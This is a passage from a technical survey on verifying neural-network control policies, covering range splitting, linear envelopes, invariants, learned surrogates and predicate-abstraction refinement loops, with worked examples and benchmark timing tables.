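A split is sound if the pieces, which may overlap, cover the whole range and each piece has bounds that hold throughout it. Using a bound outside its piece can exclude real transitions. For example, the secant of y = x² for the range from 0.4 to 0.6 is y ≤ x − 0.24, which would force y to be negative at x = 0.1. A constraint that depends on a range can therefore be added only where that range applies, while a tangent can be added at every step.

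The cases created by splitting multiply across steps, so two pieces in each of five steps give 32 combinations, on top of those from the policy's ReLUs. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to write the pieces as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Its tool, OvertPoly, divides the inputs of a curved function into triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) and bounds the function linearly on each.

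A grid of 10 by 10 cells for a function of two variables has 200 triangles. The direct encoding needs 200 binary variables, one per triangle, and 121 continuous ones, one per grid point. A compact encoding numbers the triangles in binary and needs only 8 binary variables, but 600 continuous ones, three per triangle. Each curved function needs its own set of these variables at every step.

One can also solve each piece as a separate query, which keeps the queries small and lets them run in parallel. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses this approach to verify stability. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number, similar to an energy, and if that number falls at every step, the system settles down. The method divides the states into a fixed set of boxes in advance and finds the largest possible change in the function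 over one step from each box. If that change is negative, the method has verified the box. Errors don't build up over a run because each query covers a single step. The main difficulty is then finding a suitable function.

### Linking variables that the model treats as independent

When the counterexample combines values that never occur together, the missing constraint is a relation between variables. The two connected tanks need only one equation, that their contents add up to one litre. Adding this equation is sound if no water leaks out, so someone has to establish the conservation law first.

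Pensieve, the video-streaming policy, needs a product. Suppose a chunk of video has 4 megabytes, the throughput p lies between 1 and 4 megabytes per second, and the download time d lies between 1 and 4 seconds. In reality p·d = 4. A standard set of four linear inequalities, the McCormick envelope, bounds a product over a box, and OvertPoly uses it for products of state variables. Here it reduces to

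p + d ≤ 5,  4p + d ≥ 8,  p + 4d ≥ 8.

This excludes a throughput of 4 together with a download time of 4, which the unlinked model allows. It still allows 2.5 for both, which would make the chunk 6.25 megabytes. If we split the throughput at 2, the download time must lie between 2 and 4 in one case and between 1 and 2 in the other. With new envelopes for these smaller boxes, the largest chunk that the model allows is 4.5 megabytes. Linking variables gives a coarse correction without adding cases, and splitting improves it.

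Some constraints link variables at different time steps. For the robot with slipping wheels, using a single slip factor for the whole run provides this link and reduces the number of variables. This is sound only if the real slip is constant throughout the run. If the slip can change as the tyres warm up, a single factor excludes real runs, and limiting how much the factor changes per step would be safer. A single factor also makes verification harder when the policy chooses how far to drive, because the distance travelled is then the product of two unknowns.

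Encoding several steps in one query preserves relationships between variables that separate ranges lose, but the query must contain a copy of the policy for each step. OvertPoly uses a dependency graph to shrink its queries by omitting equations that don't affect the variable in question. Omitting them adds no approximation, so it can't cause spurious counterexamples.

### Restoring inputs that a query left free

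whiRL 2.0 returns to the full query after a spurious counterexample in a query with freed input fields. A more gradual tool could restore one constraint at a time. Restoring them is sound because they were part of a valid environment model to begin with. It adds few variables, since the policy reads the field in any case.

To find which constraint to restore, one can fix the counterexample's values and use the solver to check them against all the constraints that the query left out. The unsatisfiable core then contains the constraints that conflict with those values. For example, if the number of remaining chunks jumps from 3 to 40, the core contains the rule that the count falls by one. Restoring that rule excludes every run with such a jump.

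Gradual restoration doesn't help when the policy's decision depends on all the freed fields together, because each round restores one more field until the query is back to full size. It also can't supply a constraint that the full model never contained. For example, whiRL's transition relation for Pensieve has no rule for the playback buffer, so someone has to write that rule from knowledge of the player.

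### Adding a proved invariant

Cimatti and colleagues describe a system in which k-induction needs an invariant to exclude unreachable starting states. Two numbers x and y start at 2 or more and both increase by 1 at each step, z is always their product, and the property is z ≥ x + y. The property is true, but no value of k proves it, because the induction step can start with x and y both equal to any negative whole number. The property then holds through x = y = 0 and fails at x = y = 1, where z is 1 and x + y is 2.

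The invariant "x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2" holds at the start, and adding 1 preserves it. With this invariant, one cut completes the proof. The tangent plane at (2, 2) gives z ≥ 2x + 2y − 4, which is valid because (x − 2)(y − 2) ≥ 0. Since x + y ≥ 4, this bound is at least x + y.

Adding a proved invariant is sound because every real transition is also in the model, so real runs always satisfy the invariant. For a system with a policy, the proof needs queries with at most one copy of the network, far fewer copies than a long k-induction query contains. The hard part is finding a condition that is strong enough and that transitions preserve. Amir and colleagues describe how whiRL 2.0 partly automates this search.

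The example also has a useful invariant, x < 0.22. When it holds, the policy outputs 0, and since y is not negative, the next state is no higher than x, so x stays below 0.22. Together with the two-step proof, this extends the property to every later step. Checking the invariant takes one more query with one copy of the policy.

An invariant proved in the current model can't remove a counterexample found by bounded model checking. The counterexample begins in a start state and follows the model's transitions, so it already satisfies the invariant. An invariant helps in this case only if its proof uses something the model lacks, such as the environment's exact equations.

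### Checking one linear piece of the policy exactly

Another option is to leave the linear model loose and apply the exact equations to each counterexample. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) does this for ReLU policies and queries about the network alone. A counterexample determines whether each ReLU is active or inactive, and the network is linear throughout the region where those states hold. A nonlinear solver can therefore search the whole region for a real violation without encoding the network. Its query has at most as many free variables as the network has inputs.

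The same idea works in the two-step example. Both ReLUs output 0 in the first counterexample, so the exact check tests whether any x₀ up to 0.5 leads to an x₂ of 0.22 or more when each step maps x to x − x². The highest x₂ is 0.1875, so this region contains no violation. The region where only the first ReLU is active has a maximum of 0.1924, and the real system never reaches the other two regions because x₁ is never above 0.5. The exact check therefore proves the property without any cuts.

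This check discards a whole region at a time, whereas replay discards one start state, and it is complete for the queries it covers. Its computation time depends on the number of regions, which can double with every extra ReLU. The equations also become harder to solve over several steps. In the example, x₂ is a polynomial of degree 4 in x₀, and each further step doubles the degree.

### Refinement inside a search for neural controllers

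CLIPPER, a verifier from September 2026, splits both the ranges of state variables and the policy's neurons in a single search (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Closing the Loop*). It starts with one problem that covers all runs and computes linear bounds on the states at every step. If these bounds don't prove the property, CLIPPER either halves the range of a state variable or divides the input range of a neuron, then repeats the process on both parts. Proving the property for every part proves it for the original problem, because each run lies in at least one part.

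CLIPPER computes how strongly the bound on the property depends on each variable and neuron, and splits where the estimated improvement is largest. It doesn't use a spurious counterexample to choose its splits, so it avoids solving for a trajectory in each round. The estimate may be poor, though, and the developers leave better splitting rules to future work.

The search can split the state at a later step as well as at the start. After such a split, CLIPPER recomputes the ranges for all later steps, separately for each half. In an experiment that stopped after 96 parts, this produced final sets of states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the start range, but took about 25% longer on one benchmark and 15% longer on the other.

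The benchmarks come from a 2025 competition for systems with neural controllers. CLIPPER handled 10 of 12 instances. It proved six of the eight properties that appear to hold and computed the reachable states for the four that don't. The table gives times in seconds for the four instances that OvertPoly and its predecessor OVERTVerify also support:

| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
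|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 111.0 |
| Tora | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 562.0 | 984.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 3,941.0 | 16,348.0 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The pendulum's property is false, so its times cover only computing the reachable states. The two older tools solve mixed-integer programs, while CLIPPER computes many bounds in parallel on graphics processors, so part of the gain may come from the hardware. The method also accepts policies without ReLUs, which the older encodings don't.

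CLIPPER still reports the states at each step as a box, which fits badly when the true set rotates. Its developers attribute CORA's faster times on the unicycle (13 seconds) and two navigation tasks to that tool's more flexible shapes. None of the six tools in the comparison could prove the properties of a quadrotor with 12 state variables or a spacecraft that docks in 40 steps.

### Learned surrogates with a certified error

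Good pieces are hard to choose by hand when the equations are complicated, but a neural network can learn them. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) train a small ReLU network N to approximate a system's equations f and then prove a bound on its error. They verify nonlinear models without a neural policy. Their systems run in continuous time, so f gives the rate at which the state changes.

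Under the bound, f(x) and N(x) differ by at most ε for every x in a chosen region. The surrogate model lets the state change at the rate N(x) + d, where d can be any disturbance of size up to ε. This over-approximates the real system because d = f(x) − N(x) is a permitted disturbance along any real trajectory in the region. If the real system has its own disturbance of size up to δ, the network's error must be at most ε − δ for this to hold.

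The loop alternates between two steps:

1. Train the network on sample points by gradient descent.
2. Ask dReal, the solver for nonlinear problems, for a point where the error is above the bound. If there is none, stop. Otherwise, add that point and others near it to the samples, and train again.

The counterexamples in this loop are points where the fit is poor, not trajectories that break the safety property. Suppose the network matches x² exactly at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and is linear between them. Its error is zero at these samples, but 1/64, or about 0.016, at 0.125. If the error bound were 0.01, the solver would return a point near 0.125 or another midpoint. Without this check, a small error on the samples would not bound the error between them, which was the flaw in the fitted models that Sidrane and colleagues criticised.

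After certification, Abate and colleagues divide the state space into the regions where the network is linear and pass the result to SpaceEx, a verifier for systems that switch between linear rules. The network trained for a model of a jet engine has 26 neurons, and so 2²⁶ (about 67 million) possible combinations of neuron states, but only 8 regions. A tree search finds them without trying every combination.

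They compared their method with Flow*, an established verifier that approximates the equations with polynomials. Times are in seconds:

| Model | Flow* | Neural abstraction | Share of time for certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.3 | 215 | 90% |
| Steam governor | 62 | 219 | 81% |
| Exponential | failed after 1,034 | 308 | 90% |
| Water tank | no result | 49 | below 1% |
| First model with roots | no result | 19 | 3% |
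| Second model with roots | no result | 59 | 25% |

Flow* was much faster on the jet engine and the steam governor. The method has the advantage on the last three models, whose equations contain roots. Flow* relies on derivatives, and the derivative of a root is infinite at zero. Certification doesn't need derivatives because it only compares f with N.

The surrogates also need fewer regions than a regular mesh for the same accuracy. For the steam governor, a mesh with 192 pieces had an error bound of 0.89, while networks averaging 236 regions had a bound of 0.18. Training isn't fully reliable. For the exponential model, the smallest network reached the target error of 0.5 within 300 seconds in only 5 of 10 runs, and the averages leave out the failed runs.

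None of the models has more than three variables. Abate and colleagues name the certification step and the number of regions as the main obstacles to larger models. The guarantee also holds only within the region where the solver checked the error, so a verifier must confirm that the surrogate model stays in that region.

A surrogate of this kind would combine well with a ReLU policy, as both are piecewise linear and fit into one query. In the two-step example,

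N(x) = −1/128 + 0.25x + 0.5·ReLU(x − 0.25) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 0.75)

stays within 1/128, or about 0.0078, of x² on [0, 1]. Over two steps this adds at most 0.0156 to the real maximum of 0.1924, which gives 0.208 and proves the property. It costs three extra ReLUs per step, whereas the tangents cost none. In return, it bounds x² closely from both sides, so it would also prove the property about lower limits that no cut could settle.

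Certification doesn't always need a nonlinear solver. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) describes work that encodes a network as a mixed-integer program and bounds its error with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. If the difference between f and N changes by at most 3 units per unit of distance, and every state is within 0.01 of a sample, the error anywhere is at most 0.03 above the largest error on the samples. This bound covers every state, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. The method also requires a proven Lipschitz constant for the real environment, which a simulator alone doesn't provide.

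## Splitting abstract states with new predicates

A verifier can also coarsen its model by merging concrete states into abstract states, then search for a path from one abstract state to the next. Refinement then splits an abstract state instead of tightening a constraint. For neural policies over integer variables, this approach has produced safety proofs that cover runs of any length, using queries that each contain at most one copy of the network.

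Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, introduced the method and chose the predicates by hand. A year later, members of the same group automated this choice with a refinement loop.

### Abstract states as lists of truth values

In these environments, each state variable takes integer values in a bounded range. A predicate is a linear constraint on the variables, such as x ≤ 3 or x ≤ y. An abstract state assigns true or false to every predicate and contains all concrete states that match those values. If x runs from 0 to 7, the predicates x ≥ 3 and x ≥ 5 produce three abstract states: 0–2, 3–4 and 5–7. The fourth combination, x ≥ 5 without x ≥ 3, is impossible. A set of n predicates can produce up to 2ⁿ abstract states, but the tool builds only those it can reach from the start states.

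Policy predicate abstraction has a transition from abstract state A to abstract state A′ exactly when

some x in A and some x′ in A′ satisfy T(x, x′),

where T is the transition relation with the policy already fixed. Ordinary predicate abstraction has no policy and allows any available action. Fixing the policy removes every transition that only other actions could produce.

This finite graph contains every real step of the controlled system, so it over-approximates the system's behavior. If a search from the start finds no abstract state that contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for runs of every length, and the proof needs no bound k or induction step.

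### One copy of the network per test

To build the graph, the tool runs many small queries. Each one fixes an abstract state A, an operator (a condition, an action and an update rule) and a possible successor A′. The solver then searches for a concrete state with four properties:

- It lies in A.
- It satisfies the operator's condition.
- The operator's update takes it into A′.
- The network gives the operator's action the highest score there.

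The query needs only one copy of the network, applied to the state before the update, because the query ends at the next state and does not use the policy's action there. If the solver finds a state that satisfies the query, the graph gets a transition with that state as its witness.

Vinzent and colleagues give an example with two variables, x and y, both from 0 to 5, and the single predicate x ≥ y. An operator requires x ≥ y and lowers x by 1. Without a policy, it can lead from "x ≥ y" to "x < y", for instance from x = y = 1. Suppose the network has three actions with scores n₁, n₂ and n₃, and the operator belongs to the second. The query that checks whether this transition exists under the policy then also contains the network's equations and the constraints n₂ > n₁ and n₂ > n₃. The transition is possible only from the five states with x = y ≥ 1, so it is absent from the policy's graph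 if the network prefers another action in all five.

The published encoding uses strict inequalities, so if two actions tie exactly for the highest score, the constraints fail for both, although the running policy picks one of them. The graph would then lack a real transition, which can make a proof false. Exact ties are presumably rare with trained weights, and replacing > with ≥ would fix the problem but add a few extra transitions.

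Testing transitions separately has a much smaller worst case than bounded model checking. A network with 64 hidden neurons has up to 2⁶⁴ combinations of neuron states, so five copies in one query have up to 2³²⁰, while a million separate tests with one copy each have at most about 2⁸⁴ in total. The drawback is that the witness for one transition may end in a different concrete state from the one where the next witness begins, even though both lie in the same abstract state. This is how spurious paths arise.

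### Making the tests fast enough

Even with one copy of the network, the general solver Z3 finished the graph in only a few of the 2022 experiments. The researchers therefore ran relaxed tests before the exact one. A relaxed test accepts everything the exact test accepts and may accept more, so if it returns UNSAT, the exact test would too. One relaxed test leaves out the network. Another checks only whether the policy picks the action anywhere in A, and if it doesn't, all operators with that action are ruled out at once.

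The most useful relaxation lets the state variables take any real value, so that Marabou can solve the query. In the example above, Marabou would accept x = 2.5 and y = 2, since lowering x by 1 gives 1.5. But x must be a whole number, so the tool splits the query into one with x ≤ 2 and one with x ≥ 3, and continues until it finds a whole-number solution or runs out of cases. Z3 then never has to handle the network. According to Vinzent and colleagues, this was the main thing that allowed the method to scale, and it was only slightly slower than accepting Marabou's fractional answers.

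Using too few or too many predicates can slow verification. With few predicates, each abstract state covers a large region of inputs, which makes queries about the network slow. With many, the number of abstract states grows rapidly. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers added predicates of the form v ≥ c step by step until each abstract state contained only one concrete state. Running times were usually lowest with an intermediate number of predicates. The fastest run used 40% of the full set for a task with 6 blocks to stack, and 56% for 8 blocks. These predicates described everything except the cost of moving each block, and they were enough to prove the policies safe. On a racing benchmark, however, nothing could be proved until every concrete state was separate.

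Beyond a certain number of predicates, verifying the policy was faster than analysing the environment without a policy. A fixed policy reaches far fewer states, which saved more time than the network queries added.

The researchers also tried two simpler methods. Listing every state that the policy can reach took less than a second per policy on the racing benchmark and ran out of memory, with a limit of 4 GB, on all the others. Bounded model checking found short violations but could not rule out long ones. The table gives the longest path length it had finished checking after 12 hours, for networks with two hidden layers:

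| Benchmark | 16 neurons per layer | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A 0 means that even the one-step query did not finish. That query has only one copy of the network, so the number of copies can't be the only problem. The bounded queries used Z3, while the abstraction's network queries used Marabou, so part of the difference between the methods must come from the solver.

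### Predicates from transition-spurious paths

The 2023 algorithm by Vinzent and colleagues needs no predicates from the user. It starts a CEGAR loop with no predicates, so all states form one abstract state. When the search finds an abstract path to an unsafe state, the algorithm keeps only the path's first abstract state and operator sequence. When several abstract paths share a sequence, a single refinement handles more than one of them.

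The path then goes through the two checks described under replay, first without the policy and then with it. A transition-spurious path always fails at a specific condition, either an operator's condition or the unsafe condition at the end of the path.

The algorithm adds both that condition and its weakest preconditions as predicates, because the predicates must also determine, some steps earlier, whether the condition will hold. The weakest precondition of a condition under an operator is the exact requirement a state must meet for the condition to hold after the operator is applied. It can be computed by substitution alone. If the operator replaces x by x + 2, then x ≥ 5 holds afterwards exactly when x + 2 ≥ 5 held before, so the precondition is x ≥ 3.

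A counter shows how this works over several rounds. The variable x ranges from 0 to 7 and starts at 0, and values of 5 or more are unsafe. The action "step" adds 2 to x if x is at most 5, and "wait" changes nothing. The network steps when x is at most 3 and waits otherwise, so the real run goes 0, 2, 4 and stays at 4.

| Round | Abstract states | Abstract path to an unsafe state | States reached from 0 | New predicates |
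|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–7 | no steps | 0 | x ≥ 5 |
| 2 | 0–4, 5–7 | one step | 0, 2 | x ≥ 3 |
| 3 | 0–2, 3–4, 5–7 | two steps | 0, 2, 4 | x ≥ 1 |
| 4 | 0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 | three steps | 0, 2, 4, 6 | see below |

In round 1, the only abstract state contains both the start and the unsafe states, so it counts as a violation before any step is taken. The start state 0 doesn't satisfy x ≥ 5, which becomes the first predicate. In round 2, the solver's witness for the transition is 3, which steps to 5, but the start state 0 steps to 2. The weakest precondition x ≥ 3 separates 3 from 0. Round 3 pushes this condition back one more step.

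In round 4 the path passes the first check, because the transitions allow three steps from 0 to 6. But the network waits at 4, so it never takes the third step.

### Predicates from policy-spurious paths

A path like this is policy-spurious for the start state the solver returned. The ideal new predicate would be "the network chooses this action here". But this condition defines the network's decision boundary, which can be as complicated as the network itself, so every later query would have to include the whole network. Vinzent and colleagues instead approximate the boundary with simple bounds on single variables.

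In a small example, the state consists of x, which ranges from 0 to 7, and b, which is 0 or 1. The action "jump" sets x to 7, and "wait" changes nothing. The network jumps only if b = 1. The system starts at (x, b) = (0, 0), and x = 7 is unsafe. Since b never changes, the real system waits at (0, 0) forever.

The first round adds the predicate x ≥ 7, as in the counter example, which leaves two abstract states. The solver then checks whether the network can jump from "x below 7" to "x = 7" and returns the witness (3, 1). This gives an abstract path of one jump. The transition check succeeds because a jump from (0, 0) leads to the unsafe state (7, 0). However, the network outputs "wait" at (0, 0), so the path is policy-spurious, with (0, 0) as the failure state.

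Witness splitting compares the failure state with the witness, a state where the network does choose the required action. For each variable v whose value differs between the two, it adds a predicate that separates them. If the failure state has the lower value, the predicate is v < w, where w is the witness's value, and otherwise it is v > w. Here the new predicates are x < 3 and b < 1.

The start now belongs to the abstract state with x < 3 and b < 1, which contains (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). The network waits in all three, so the only transition leads back to the same abstract state. No unsafe state is reachable, so the policy is safe. The proof needed only b < 1. The method also added x < 3 because the witness happened to differ in x as well. With the witness (0, 1), it would have added only b < 1.

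Concretization exclusion ignores the witness and separates the failure state from every other state. For each variable v with value s(v) in the failure state, it adds the predicates v ≤ s(v) − 1 and v ≥ s(v) + 1. At (0, 0), the useful predicates are x ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1, since neither variable can fall below 0. The start state is then alone in its abstract state, and the proof succeeds here too.

With 10 variables, concretization exclusion can add 20 predicates, while witness splitting adds at most 10. Both methods also add the weakest preconditions of these predicates for each step back to the start of the path, so a failure after three steps can multiply these numbers by four, to 80 and 40.

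Witness splitting also resolves the example with the counter. The failure state is 4 and the only possible witness is 3, so the new predicate is x > 3. Its weakest precondition is x > 1 one step earlier and x > −1 two steps earlier, which always holds. The predicates now separate all the states from 0 to 4, and the search finds only 0, 2 and 4, so the policy is safe.

As in any sound refinement loop, a bad choice of predicates can't make a proof false, because the tool recomputes the transitions between the new groups from the exact environment and the network.

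### Why the loop always ends

Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop reaches the right answer after finitely many rounds. Every refinement separates two concrete states that shared an abstract state, so with N concrete states there can be at most N − 1 refinements. After that, each concrete state has its own abstract state and no spurious path is possible. In the example with x and b, N is 16.

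Let the abstract path run through A₀, A₁, …, Aᵢ, where i is the position at which the check fails. There are two sequences of concrete states to compare:

- The checked run s₀, s₁, …, sᵢ follows the operators from the start and fails at sᵢ.
- The witnesses w₀, w₁, …, wᵢ are the states that justified the abstract transitions. Each wⱼ lies in Aⱼ, and its successor lies in Aⱼ₊₁ but may differ from wⱼ₊₁.

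The refinement adds a condition φᵢ and its weakest preconditions φᵢ₋₁, …, φ₀. In each kind of refinement, φᵢ has different truth values at sᵢ and wᵢ. After a transition failure, φᵢ is the condition that failed, which wᵢ satisfies and sᵢ doesn't. Witness splitting chooses φᵢ to separate the two states, and concretization exclusion chooses φᵢ to separate sᵢ from every other state.

The rest takes three steps:

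1. By the definition of a weakest precondition, φ₀ has the same value at s₀ as φᵢ has at sᵢ.
2. Suppose the new predicates separate the successor of some wⱼ from wⱼ₊₁. Both lay in Aⱼ₊₁, so two merged states are now apart, and the claim holds.
3. Suppose they don't. Then the truth value passes unchanged along the witnesses, and φ₀ has the same value at w₀ as φᵢ has at wᵢ. That value differs from the one at s₀. Since s₀ and w₀ both lay in A₀, two merged states are again apart.

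In round 4 of the counter example, the start abstract state contains only 0, so the refinement has to split a later abstract state. If the second witness was 1, the predicate x > 1 separates it from 2, the state the first step actually reaches. If the second witness was 2, the predicate x > 3 separates its successor, 4, from the third witness, 3.

The argument needs only one tested start state per round, which is why the incomplete policy check is enough.

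### Searching for the unsafe path first

A round can stop as soon as it finds one abstract path to an unsafe state, so building the whole graph each time would waste a lot of work. The 2023 tool instead counts, for each abstract state it reaches, the predicates whose truth values differ from those the unsafe condition requires, and expands the state with the lowest count first. For example, if "unsafe" means x ≥ 5 and y ≤ 2, an abstract state in which both predicates are true has a count of 0, and one in which both are false has a count of 2.

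The tool also reuses results from earlier rounds. If there was no transition between two abstract states, there is none between their parts. If there was one, there is also one between the parts that contain its witness and successor, so no query is needed.

### Results on 27 policies

The benchmarks come from planning research. In Blocksworld, the policy stacks blocks and must keep the number of blocks on the table below a limit. In the 8-puzzle, it slides tiles and must avoid certain positions. Transport is the truck task mentioned earlier. Moves in Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle can fail, which raises the cost of moving that block or tile. "Cost-aware" policies take these costs into account, and "cost-ignoring" ones don't. The verifier assumes that any move may fail at any time. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann)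 extends the method to failure probabilities, which are covered in "Counterexamples and refinement for probabilistic safety bounds".

Each run had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. With witness splitting, the tool proved 14 of the 27 policies safe, found violations in 6 and left 7 unsolved:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Safe | Unsafe | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 32 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
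| 64 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Network size therefore clearly limits the method, even though the largest of these networks has only 128 hidden neurons. The successful proofs used 19 to 128 predicates. The largest proof, for an 8-puzzle policy with 64 neurons per layer, took 66 rounds and almost the full 12 hours. Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit at about 80 predicates, with exceptions. Across the 14 proofs, the policy caused the refinement in about a quarter of the rounds, and the transitions caused it in nearly all the others. This makes sense because the method starts without predicates and must first capture the basic behaviour of the environment.

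Concretization exclusion was faster than witness splitting on 11 policies, mostly the easier ones, but solved 3 fewer in total. On one Transport policy it took 335 seconds, while witness splitting took 1.3 seconds.

The heuristic search made the biggest difference. Without it, the tool solved 13 policies instead of 20. On a cost-aware policy for 8 blocks, the time to find a violation rose from 169 seconds to 28,757. Reusing earlier results helped in 17 cases, mostly only slightly. In one case it cut the time from 5,041 seconds to 604, but in another it increased the time from 20,036 seconds to 29,156.

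For comparison, the researchers encoded the same policies for nuXmv and ran six of its methods. Five of these can prove safety in principle, but none proved a single policy safe. Two methods, IC3 and explicit predicate abstraction, never finished at all. On the unsafe policies, nuXmv was often competitive. Times are in seconds:

| Unsafe policy | Neurons per layer | Steps to the violation | Witness splitting | Fastest nuXmv method |
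|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 blocks, cost-aware | 16 | 2 | 169 | 7.8 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring | 16 | 2 | 281 | 16.5 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | 16 | 4 | 8,039 | 811 |
| Transport | 16 | 1 | 1.3 | 246 |
| Transport | 32 | 1 | 64 | 1,500 |
| Transport | 64 | 1 | 1.4 | 15.7 |

On the blocks and puzzle policies, nuXmv was 10 to 22 times faster than the refinement loop. Bounded methods do well when the violation is only a few steps away and the network is small, whereas the loop needed 13 to 30 rounds to find the same path. On Transport, the loop was 11 to 190 times faster. A user who suspects a short violation should probably run a bounded search first and use the abstraction for the proof.

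The results provide less evidence about other specialised tools, because the comparison doesn't include k-induction with Marabou, as in whiRL 2.0, so it is unclear how much of the success in proving safety comes from the abstraction and how much from the solver.

### Choosing predicates that matter to the policy

Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable that differs, even if it doesn't affect the network's decision. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to keep only the relevant variables. Their method adapts VeriX, a technique that explains an image classifier's decision by finding the pixels it depends on.

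The method starts at the witness and lets variables move up to a fraction ε of the way towards the failure state. It checks the variables one by one, in increasing order of their effect on the network's scores. For each one, Marabou determines whether the network's choice could change if this variable and all those already marked irrelevant moved by up to ε. If the choice can't change, the variable is marked irrelevant too. A binary search finds the smallest ε, to within 0.05, at which some variable becomes relevant.

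In the example with x and b, the witness is (3, 1) and the failure state is (0, 0). The network jumps whenever b = 1, so changing x from 3 to 0 does not affect its decision. The method therefore keeps only b and adds only the predicate b < 1.

The researchers also varied the position of the cut. Suppose b ran from 0 to 9 and the network jumped from 5 up, with the failure state at b = 0 and the witness at b = 9. Cutting at the witness adds the predicate b < 9, which leaves 0 merged with 5, 6, 7 and 8. If the solver kept returning the highest value, the loop would need five rounds to reach b < 5. Cutting halfway would separate 0–4 from 5–9 immediately. Another option is to cut at the distance given by ε, which estimates where the decision changes.

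The experiments covered 18 of the earlier policies and seven configurations, each with 10 random seeds. At least one configuration solved 16 of the 18. No configuration won overall:

- Configurations with the VeriX-based selection were fastest on 7 policies.
- Configurations that kept all variables were fastest on 5.
- Choosing only the single most sensitive variable was fastest on 3.
- Choosing variables and cuts at random was fastest on 1.

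On 9 policies, all seven configurations, including the random one, were within the same order of magnitude. The spread between seeds was often as large as the average time, probably because the solver's choice of witness affects everything that follows. Despite the example above, cutting at the witness did better overall than cutting halfway, and it was faster on 11 policies when all variables were kept.

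For 8 blocks and 16 neurons per layer, the selection reduced the average number of predicates added by policy refinements from 27 to 11, as intended. But the loop needed 52 rounds instead of 36, and the final set had 62 predicates in both cases. Vinzent and colleagues call the results highly inconclusive and suspect that the benchmarks are too small to show the problem the method addresses.

### Policies that get stuck

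The experiments up to 2023 let a policy choose an action that is impossible in the current state, such as moving a block from under another one. The run then stops and can no longer reach an unsafe state, so a policy can count as safe because it gets stuck. In practice, developers usually have the policy take the highest-scoring applicable action.

Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, added this restriction to the verifier. It makes the transition test harder because, for every other action, the query must now require that the chosen action has the higher score or that the other action is not applicable. An action is inapplicable if each of its operators has a condition that fails. With 5 operators of 3 conditions each, a single list of all cases would have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, plus the case of the higher score. They instead write one constraint per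 operator, which gives 5 constraints with 4 cases each. They also drop every case that the current abstract state already decides. For instance, if an action can't be applicable anywhere in A, they drop its constraints.

They also changed the property so that a run ends when it reaches the goal. An unsafe state that the system could reach only after finishing its task no longer counts as a violation.

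These simplifications cut the time for one 4-block policy from 41,459 seconds to 40. The paper's abstract says that they bring performance close to that of verification without the restriction, which is true for the 8-puzzle and some small Blocksworld tasks. For 6 blocks and 16 neurons per layer, however, the tool took 22,756 seconds, against 98 without the restriction, and it solved four fewer Blocksworld policies overall.

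The restriction also changed some verdicts. The 2023 experiments had proved the cost-ignoring 8-puzzle policies with 32 and 64 neurons per layer safe when they may get stuck, but both are unsafe when they must choose an applicable action. At least 2 of the 14 safety proofs from 2023 therefore depended on the policy getting stuck. Those proofs were correct, but their transition relation would not describe a system that filters out impossible actions before it acts.

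### Policies made of decision trees

The loop uses the network only in the transition test and when it runs the policy on concrete states, so it can handle any policy for which a solver can perform the transition test. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues replaced the network with sums of decision trees, and replaced the solver Marabou with Veritas, which handles such sums.

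Veritas accepts only a separate range for each variable, so it can't directly express a constraint like y − x = 3. The workaround adds a small tree to the policy for each combination of values that violates the constraint. Each tree lowers the score of the action in question so much that the policy can't select it for those values. The number of trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a constraint, but the constraints in these problems involve few variables.

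Tree policies trained to imitate neural policies did their tasks about as well as the networks and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. If a tree policy is good enough for the task, replacing the network may therefore help verification more than choosing better predicates. The method was faster than nuXmv in many cases and slower in others.

One of their benchmarks, a small robot that must not drive into a wall a given number of steps ahead, has real-valued state variables and therefore infinitely many concrete states. The abstract graph is still finite for any set of predicates, and a proof of safety is still valid, but the refinement loop is no longer guaranteed to end.

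## Counterexamples and refinement for probabilistic safety bounds

So far, one real trajectory into an unsafe state has been enough to refute a property. That standard is too strict for a system in which blocks slip or packets get lost, because a violation is nearly always possible. A probabilistic safety property instead requires that, from every permitted start state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most a bound p.

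If the bound p on the probability of reaching an unsafe state is 0, the property is the same as the earlier, non-probabilistic one. If p = 0.5, replaying one trajectory gives almost no evidence about whether the policy meets the bound. A replay that ends in an unsafe state shows only that the probability is above zero, and a policy that meets the bound may produce such a run quite often.

### What a counterexample consists of

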